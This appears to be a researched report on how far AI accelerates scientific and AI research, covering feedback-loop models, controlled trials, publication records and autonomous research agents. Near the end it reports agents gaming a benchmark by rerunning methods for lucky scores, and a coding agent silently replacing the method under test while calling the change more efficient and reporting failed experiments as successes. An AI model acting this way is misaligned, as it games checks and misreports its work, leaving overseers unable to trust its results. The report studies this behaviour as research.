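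| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

The first and last rows apply their formula to the other estimates and keep the growth of research inputs the same. At ten times a year, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. That may be too generous, because the tenfold estimate is more recent and covers more of AI development, and research inputs may also have grown faster by then. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers researchers need than for determining whether acceleration has begun.

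Newer evidence suggests that AI is considerably speeding up AI research that people still run. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working autonomously (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

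A doubling of this kind doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because the condition assumes constant computing power and Anthropic's computing power kept growing. The index also covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports the further objections that Anthropic redacted too much of the evidence for outsiders to check it properly, and that the company's spending on computing power appears to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

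### When people or computing power run short

The loop weakens if AI can do only part of AI research, for instance if it writes code and runs experiments but can't choose well among research directions. As AI work grows, human judgement increasingly limits progress, so b shrinks. The sum may then fall below 1, in which case the acceleration is temporary.

The effort formula from the previous section shows how quickly this could happen. With equal weights, and with human work fixed at 1, the response of research effort to more AI work K is 1/(1 + K) at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and √K/(1 + √K) at an elasticity of 2. Suppose that the three-part product starts at 1.5, comfortably above the threshold, and that nothing else changes:

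| AI work (K), with human work at 1 | Loop strength, AI needs people (0.5) | Loop strength, AI can replace people (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.7 |

If AI needs people, the acceleration stops sustaining itself once AI work has doubled, but if AI can replace them, the feedback loop gets stronger. Research autonomy could therefore matter more in AI research than in a single biology project, because it affects whether gains build on one another.

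World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of the wider economy in which growth becomes explosive once AI has automated only 13% of tasks. The model leaves out bottlenecks from weak links. The article's economists expect these in practice, although automating new tasks fast enough could offset them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The test covers only one task, but its result fits the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements.

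Even AI that fully replaces human researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume such AI and ask whether more thinking can make up for limited computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, progress in algorithms could become explosive, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, progress could become explosive only if each improvement made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. They consider that implausible.

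They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more computing when researchers become relatively more expensive. With 27 yearly observations, they found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power and −0.10 when they counted experiments close in size to the companies' largest models. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

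The two versions give opposite answers because they measure the price of computing differently. In one, the price of a unit of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing per researcher, which looks like they were substituting computing for researchers. In the other, models grew so quickly that an experiment near their full size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't do without large experiments.

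Both estimates have a weak basis. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It would cause errors if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the ratio was constant at a value other than a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which is very different from a third of training.

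Other checks gave elasticities between 0.89 and 2.77 for raw computing and between −0.77 and 0.13 for large experiments. Whitfill and Wu say the results stay qualitatively similar, but the raw-computing range extends below 1, so even that version doesn't clearly show that the two inputs are substitutes.

The choice between the versions depends partly on how well small experiments predict results in large models. AI systems doing research could get more out of the same computing power if they were better than people at such predictions. Human researchers could also use this gain in capability if AI only advised them.

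Even if the loop sustains itself, it may not produce the AI that Amodei's forecast for biology requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. AI could improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics or coding, but more slowly at planning an animal study or judging whether a surprising result is real. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, although an advanced narrow system might discover training methods that improve AI's other abilities.

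## Controlled experiments on AI help with research tasks

Staff surveys, like the one behind Anthropic's fourfold productivity estimate, ask people to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. A randomised trial instead randomly assigns who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. Most such trials compare people with and without an AI tool, which measures what a human-directed tool adds but not what autonomy would add. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead vary how many of the decisions people make themselves.

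### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far of AI help for beginners in a physical biology laboratory. They were worried that AI might help beginners acquire skills that threaten biosecurity. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked independently on five tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

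Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). Both the researchers and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had expected much more.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
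| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters could still be partly right about the effect of AI, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the main analysis. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but a threefold effect is unlikely. People with AI also got further before they got stuck. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with AI succeeded, and on one task they finished about six days sooner.

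The participants asked the questions and did everything by hand, which puts the AI at level 0 or 1 on King's scale. This may explain some of the disappointing result, since beginners often don't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An AI that directed the work would not need a beginner to ask the right question. But the models also often gave wrong answers on the hardest design work, and more autonomy would not have corrected those. The trial is weak evidence about how much trained biologists gain, and its models are now more than a year old.

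### Experienced software developers

METR's trials with software developers bear more directly on AI research, which is largely software work. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects that would take an hour or two. It then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

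That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table gives the change in time as a duration speedup.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Duration speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
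| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR (2026) got much higher numbers without randomisation, by having an AI judge how long its own staff's tasks would have taken without AI. The time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR's researcher calls a soft upper bound.

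In the follow-up, some developers also gave a task to an agent, worked on something unrelated while they waited, and then could not say how long each task had taken. The trial was designed to measure how long tasks took, but an agent that works unattended may mainly raise throughput. METR is considering trials that assign each developer to AI or no AI for all their work. That would measure throughput better but make recruitment harder, since more and more developers don't want to work without AI.

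### Human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

To separate the effect of autonomy from that of using AI in general, researchers have to give the same task to people who direct an AI and to an AI that works mostly alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Teams checked published social science by trying to reproduce a paper's numbers, looking for errors and testing whether the results held up under other reasonable analyses.

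Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams used no AI, some used it as an assistant, and some had to guide an AI as little as possible while it did the checking. Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams reproduced results equally often, and both did substantially better than AI-led teams. The working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reports that teams without AI found the most major errors. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led ones. AI-led teams were also 25 percentage points less likely to propose comprehensive robustness checks and 33 points less likely to carry them out.

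In this trial, AI assistance didn't improve the work, and more autonomy made it worse. But the paper first appeared in 2025, so the teams used models that are several generations old. Checking a finished paper is also a narrower job than producing one. A newer experiment covers the whole process from question to manuscript.

### One model with and without human approval

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science projects, 100 times autonomously and 100 times under supervision. In the autonomous version, agents chose the question, prepared the data, wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper without stopping. In the supervised version, agents used the same reasoning prompts, but a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Three experts then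 judged the runs.

| Share of runs | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| The data can answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible method for showing cause and effect | 65% | 31% |
| Reported results match the analysis | 78% | 29% |
| At least one critical failure | 16% | 72% |

Human approval does not explain all of the difference, because the supervised version also prepared and analysed the data with fixed programs, while the autonomous version relied on code that the model wrote. A further 80 runs suggest that the programs and the approvals each helped. The 16% figure overstates how well the supervised version did, since 35% of its runs still lacked a credible method. A person could refuse to approve a flawed project, which prevents a false claim but doesn't produce a finding.

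At these rates, if a project is usable when its method is credible, 100 usable projects take roughly 154 supervised runs (100/0.65) or 323 autonomous ones (100/0.31). Running twice as many projects is easy when they need only computing power, but someone would have to identify the 223 unusable autonomous projects. Autonomy therefore increases useful output only if sorting the results takes less human time than approving the projects along the way. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on approvals, so the experiment doesn't show which takes longer.

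Zhu and colleagues also model how a researcher should divide attention between approving particular steps and overseeing the project generally. The best share for approvals is

λ = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ × n × ψ_A / ψ_Z)

n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at a step, and χ is higher when those candidates are more alike. ψ_A and ψ_Z are the productivity of approvals and of general oversight. With χ = 1, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2, the share is 52% for four candidates and 69% for eight. It is zero, meaning no approvals, when χ × n × ψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z. More AI output therefore calls for more attention to approvals, but only because of the model's assumption that each extra candidate adds coordination work.

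The gap in critical failures was widest for a Chinese population register from the Qing dynasty, at 16% against 88%. A search of the medical literature database PubMed returned two results for this data set, compared with 18,601 for the best-known of the four. Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervision helps most where the model has seen little similar work. The evidence is thin, since each version had only 25 runs per data set and the smallest gap was not on the best-known one. If the pattern is real, supervision is easiest to drop in well-studied areas, but forecasts of new discoveries depend heavily on unfamiliar ones.

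### Three levels of human control in SAGA

Biology and chemistry have a comparison of this kind too. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, built SAGA, a system that designs molecules, materials and industrial processes. If an ordinary optimisation program has to maximise predicted antibacterial activity, it may produce molecules that score well but make poor drugs. SAGA's agents look for such problems in each round of results, propose an additional target, write a program that scores it and optimise again. The system has three modes:

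- In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise both the analysis of each round and the new targets.
- In semi-pilot mode, scientists comment only on the analysis.
- In autopilot mode, the agents do all of this themselves, once people have set the overall goal.

Du and colleagues gave each mode the same starting goals and compared the designs on measures withheld from the system during the runs. For superhard materials, autopilot did about as well as the other modes on all five measures. For DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells, scientists' feedback clearly improved the designs, but autopilot still matched the other modes on specificity to those cells and did better on diversity and stability. For a chemical separation process, some results varied more when people intervened less.

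On these tasks, letting the system choose the next target seems to lower scores little. But the scores come from computer models, and laboratory tests are harder to pass. In the laboratory, four of 28 compounds strongly inhibited bacteria when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and only one of the four had little effect on human cells. Three of 24 designed antibody fragments bound to their target. Du and colleagues report these results for SAGA as a whole, so it's unclear whether designs from autopilot pass laboratory tests as often as designs that scientists helped shape.

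SAGA also works only with targets that a program can score, and people usually decide in advance what kind of thing it should design. It could not yet choose between looking for a small molecule and looking for an antibody if asked to cure a disease. Even in autopilot mode it belongs at level 3, so the comparison covers autonomy within a fixed question.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare AI agents with experienced researchers. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain small language models to stop a particular kind of misbehaviour. The ten kinds included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results and building on one another's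 methods. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of AI safety experience had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the researchers' proposals closed 20%.

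Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas but the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. The design does not separate the quality of the agents' ideas from the number of attempts they had. Giving the 28 researchers the same agents to run and refine their ideas would have tested autonomy more fairly. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

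A second experiment in the study tests whether agents do better when a person chooses their starting point. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from one researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that a person's choice of starting point adds little on a well-studied problem with a clear score. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon the researcher's idea after a fair try, and all of them read the same survey of earlier research.

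A second AI had to approve the agents' code before each run, and a separate program scored the results. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Automatic checks of this kind can replace human approval when a benchmark defines success. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

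### The missing trial

A decisive experiment would give one open scientific question to researchers who direct an AI tool and to the same AI working alone. It would follow both for months, then compare their confirmed findings and hours of human work. No published trial appears to have done this. Brodeur's trial comes closest to randomising people, and Zhu's comes closest to covering a whole project, but neither produced laboratory-confirmed findings.

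Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that few studies examine how scientists work with AI because studies with human participants are expensive and researchers get more reward for building autonomous systems. Their small test shows that the design of the collaboration affects performance. An agent that had no way to ask the user questions scored 0.39 on ten research tasks. When it was able and encouraged to ask, it asked only once and scored 0.36. When it had to ask before every action, it asked 92 times and scored 0.24. The agent received only an automatic instruction to continue, so the test measured the harm from interruptions without the benefit of useful answers.

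The comparison should also count the time people need to agree on what the AI has produced. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) asked teams to write an empirical paper with several AI tools. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and private conversations with the AI made it harder to reach a shared understanding of the work. This was only a pilot, but it points to a limit that a study of individual users would miss.

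### From short tasks to decades of science

The tasks in these experiments took hours, days or weeks, and most had a clear test of success. The way tasks are selected can narrow the range further. A developer in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that well-scoped tasks felt suitable for the study. The developer left out large, open-ended tasks, although AI might have sped those up more.

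Short trials can still measure how much faster AI makes a step and how often it fails, and both matter over decades. The failure rate matters more when projects depend on one another. If five projects each build on the last, nobody catches a critical failure in between, and the failure rates are those in Zhu's experiment, the chance that all five are sound is 42% with supervision (0.84⁵) and 0.2% without it (0.28⁵). Scientists would notice some failures when the next experiment didn't work, but by then they might have spent a year on cell cultures and animals. When projects are independent, as in a search through many drug candidates, scientists can drop a failed one.

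Longer trials would measure such chains directly, but AI would change before they finished. Hong and colleagues added two new models during their eight-week trial, and a trial of a three-year biology project would end with AI several generations old. Amodei's forecast also assumes AI far more capable than any in these experiments. Repeating a short experiment with each new model would be more practical. If the 56-percentage-point gap between Zhu's two versions shrank towards zero over several generations, forecasts that remove people from most decisions would become more credible, at least for research that runs entirely on a computer.

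## Records of scientists who use AI as a tool

Publication databases cover scientists' whole careers, whereas no trial follows scientists for decades. The databases mostly record the use of AI as a human-directed tool, because until recently scientists had little else. They show how these tools have affected research in practice, although nobody assigned the tools at random.

### Three times as many papers

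Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for AI use in 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology published between 1980 and 2025. They trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise AI papers from titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that falls when the model misses AI papers or flags others by mistake. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

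Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use it become project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

These figures compare different people, so they do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Scientists with more money, staff and data are probably more likely to try AI, and they would publish more anyway. The definition of an AI user can also create a gap in output by itself. The career analysis counts a scientist as an AI user after at least one AI paper, so prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI and AI had no effect on output, a scientist with 60 papers would have a 36% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 7% for a scientist with 10.

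The advantage remains when Hao and colleagues compare scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real effect more plausible. But they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, so the 3.02 is better read as a generous upper limit than as an estimate.

Team size gives a smaller figure. AI papers average about 5.6 authors and other papers 6.9, with junior scientists accounting for most of the difference. If every author did the same amount of work, the same scientists could write about 1.24 times as many AI papers as other papers. Selection affects this figure too, since a project on a computer needs fewer people than one in a laboratory.

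### What AlphaFold sped up

AlphaFold 2 is the best-documented tool without autonomy. Scientists decide which protein to look at and what to do with the predicted structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe the experimental work it might have replaced. Solving one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, while databases held the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions.

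In a 2020 test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 on average. Assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy, and until 2016 the winning teams had rarely scored above 40. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021, and more than 200 million a year later. Google DeepMind (2025) says over 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold.

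Hill and Stein find that structural biologists went on solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study period came from data collected after the release, so the biologists were not just finishing old projects. One reason is that AlphaFold makes errors. A comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures found that it had misplaced about 10% of the amino acids it was most confident about. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want the shape the protein takes when a drug binds to it. Scientists may also prefer the work they trained for.

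AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures made experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Projects without a similar known structure used to be about 40 percentage points less likely than others to take this shortcut, but by early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. By then, among projects that had no similar known structure but took the shortcut and named their starting model, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction.

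This shortened one stage without raising the number of structures, probably because the other stages still take time and often fail. Researchers have to produce the protein, purify it and, for X-ray work, crystallise it. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3% of the proteins chosen by a large structure-solving programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 reached the public archive.

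AlphaFold had a clearer effect on research that uses structures. Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins, comparing those that already had an experimental structure with those that did not. Papers about the second group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold's release. The result shows that scientists shifted their attention, but not how much total research increased, since some of the new papers may have replaced papers about other proteins.

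Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study fertilisation in zebrafish. The team knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-studied protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that three sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and they then ran experiments to test the idea.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Before looking for a drug, researchers usually have to show what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes extensive work in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease had increased by 2024, so drug research may follow.

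### Whether tools widen or narrow research

Faster research is worth less if scientists all work on the same questions. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared batches of AI papers with batches of other papers and found that the AI batches covered 4.63% less of the space. This is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a decline over time, and AI papers are too small a share of the total to have narrowed science much so far.

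The narrowing seems to come from the availability of data. AI papers cluster in topics where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding explain almost none of the pattern. Papers that cite the same AI paper are also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more researchers are working in parallel without building on each other's results.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that use AI tend to combine ideas in more novel ways and attract more citations, although the size of the benefit depends on how scientists use AI. The two findings are compatible, since each paper can be unusual while the papers as a group concentrate where the data are best.

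AlphaFold could have widened research because it covers nearly every known protein, including those that scientists had neglected. Hill and Stein's results support this for papers about what proteins do, but Mohnen and Gans found the opposite for experimental structures. Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well received 41% more new structures than they otherwise would have, and those that already had a structure received 64% more. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and these proteins were more often close relatives of ones already solved.

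The 41% increase may still be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein report, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and part of the increase may be work that moved from one group to the other. Their other results make sense if a good prediction removes much of the reason for solving a protein's first structure but makes it easier to study how the protein moves or binds to a drug. This shift could slow later progress, because future AI systems will learn from the structures that laboratories solve now and will have fewer examples of unfamiliar shapes.

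AI tools might also widen research by bringing fields together. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 692 heads of structural biology laboratories who published work using AlphaFold with 2,822 who did not. Using AlphaFold increased collaboration with computer scientists by only 0.48% and had no measurable effect on collaboration with other fields. One reason may be that the tool became easy to use without a specialist.

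Economic models disagree about the effects of better AI tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how distant the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of more distant ideas fail more often but bring larger rewards. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies first combine more distant ideas. Beyond a certain point they may return to safer combinations, because their competitors also innovate faster and a breakthrough earns money for less time.

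The economist Joshua Gans's models, as Bazzichi and colleagues summarise them, give the reverse order. AI of limited ability makes it easier to fill gaps in familiar areas, so scientists do more incremental work, and only highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work. Gans's result depends on AI's ability and the other model's on competition, so both effects could occur at once. Little data supports either model yet. The narrowing Hao reports fits the early stage of Gans's models, but it could also be a lasting result of scientists' preference for good data.

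### Writing code and releasing software

Researchers can follow software from the first line of code to the finished product, but they can rarely follow work in biology from start to finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the year before, when fewer people had such tools.

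The tools differ in autonomy. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches and approves. An unattended agent works on a task alone and then submits a proposed change for review, which makes it roughly level 2 on King's scale. The table shows how much each tool added to a developer's output after 21 to 30 weeks, compared with before adoption. The last column combines all three.

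| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Unattended agent | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

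The commits row shows the widely reported 180% increase, and the releases row shows a 30% increase. Only the commits figure includes unattended agents, since they cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Developers may start using a tool just when they are about to work harder, which would exaggerate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that do not use AI. Developers who started paying for GitHub's premium plan soon returned to their old level. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled about 23% above it, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

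An early step can speed up without the end product doing so because each later step combines the extra material with human work that hasn't changed. In their model, if output at one step rises by a factor A, output at the next rises by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier step's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the human work at the next step. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28, so the predicted increase in files is a factor of (0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.54. Using each result as the input to the next step gives 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases.

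Under the same formula, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people's work on the later steps would be the constraint. Demirer and colleagues treat the fit as suggestive, since it assumes the same two parameters at every step.

More releases don't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Biologists face a similar limit when they have to read, check and build on more papers.

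Code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. The same may have happened at a company with a "2x" mandate, judging by the title of a long-term study of it, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Such a mandate can also inflate counts of finished work, because developers can split one change into several.

### Forecasts that allow only tools

These records give little support to a forecast of tenfold progress from tools like those used so far. If AI caused all of the 3.02-fold difference in papers, and papers measured progress, a decade would bring about 30 years of progress at the old rate, well short of the 50 to 100 years in Amodei's forecast. If science sped up as much as software releases did, a decade would bring 13 years of progress, close to the roughly 14 that the Genesis Mission's goal implies. The more modest forecasts therefore do not clearly need autonomous AI.

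AlphaFold shows why fully replacing one step doesn't produce a tenfold gain. Hill and Stein put the usual time to develop a drug at 10 to 15 years. If solving a structure took two years of a 12-year project and held up all other work, an instant prediction would shorten the project to ten years, a duration speedup of 1.2.

A stronger tool could help with more of the steps. In Demirer's model, a tool that doubled what people could do at every step, including review, would double releases, with people still taking part in every step. For a tenfold gain, people would have to become ten times as effective at every step, including deciding whether a result is right. Supervised agents already help beyond the first step, since they raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from extra code alone. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits also rose sharply after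 Anthropic released the more capable model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The records are too recent to show whether releases will also rise.

These records also contain no comparison with autonomous AI researchers, whose contribution would depend on which step limits progress. In software, much of the remaining work is human review, which a reliable autonomous system could take over. In the AlphaFold case, the remaining work is largely experiments in cells and animals, where autonomy would mainly increase the number of experiments, given enough laboratories.

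## AI systems that carry out research projects themselves

Several groups have given AI a whole research project, or most of one, and published the results. These case reports can't measure a speedup, because nobody ran the same project without AI and groups are more likely to publicise successes. But they show which decisions people still made and who judged the results.

### Machine-learning papers written by AI

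Machine learning is the easiest field to automate because its experiments are programs. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built The AI Scientist to automate machine learning research and described it in *Nature* in March 2026. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, the system wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a top-tier AI conference, where almost a third of human-written papers failed.

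Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. Workshops are smaller events that accept most submissions, so the review was easier than in the conference's main programme, which rejects most. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the usual bar for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made a final decision on it.

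People supplied the topic, and Sakana's researchers picked three of the 40 ideas the system generated (Trehan and Chopra, 2026, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*). The system wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and wrote the papers alone. One acceptable workshop paper from 40 ideas is a modest yield, and it would probably have been lower if people hadn't selected the ideas.

Trehan and Chopra tried to get further with less scaffolding. They divided research among six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated ideas, proposed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised plans and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People chose three areas of machine learning and a collection of more than 135 papers for the agents to combine into new ideas. They settled on four ideas after asking the original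 papers' authors whether the ideas were good and feasible.

Three of the four projects failed. In one, the agents were supposed to combine two existing methods for planning in a simulated world. When training stopped at 1% because of time limits, the coding agent switched to a simpler standard method, which could run but no longer tested the idea, and described the change as more efficient. In another project, the plan assumed a fixed data set, although the chosen method has to collect new data as it learns. The agents also ran a test even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

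The agents rarely noticed such problems. They reported success when experiments had clearly failed, partly because they relied on their own summaries instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra built an agent to decide what to do after a failure but seldom used it, because people ended most of the failed runs themselves.

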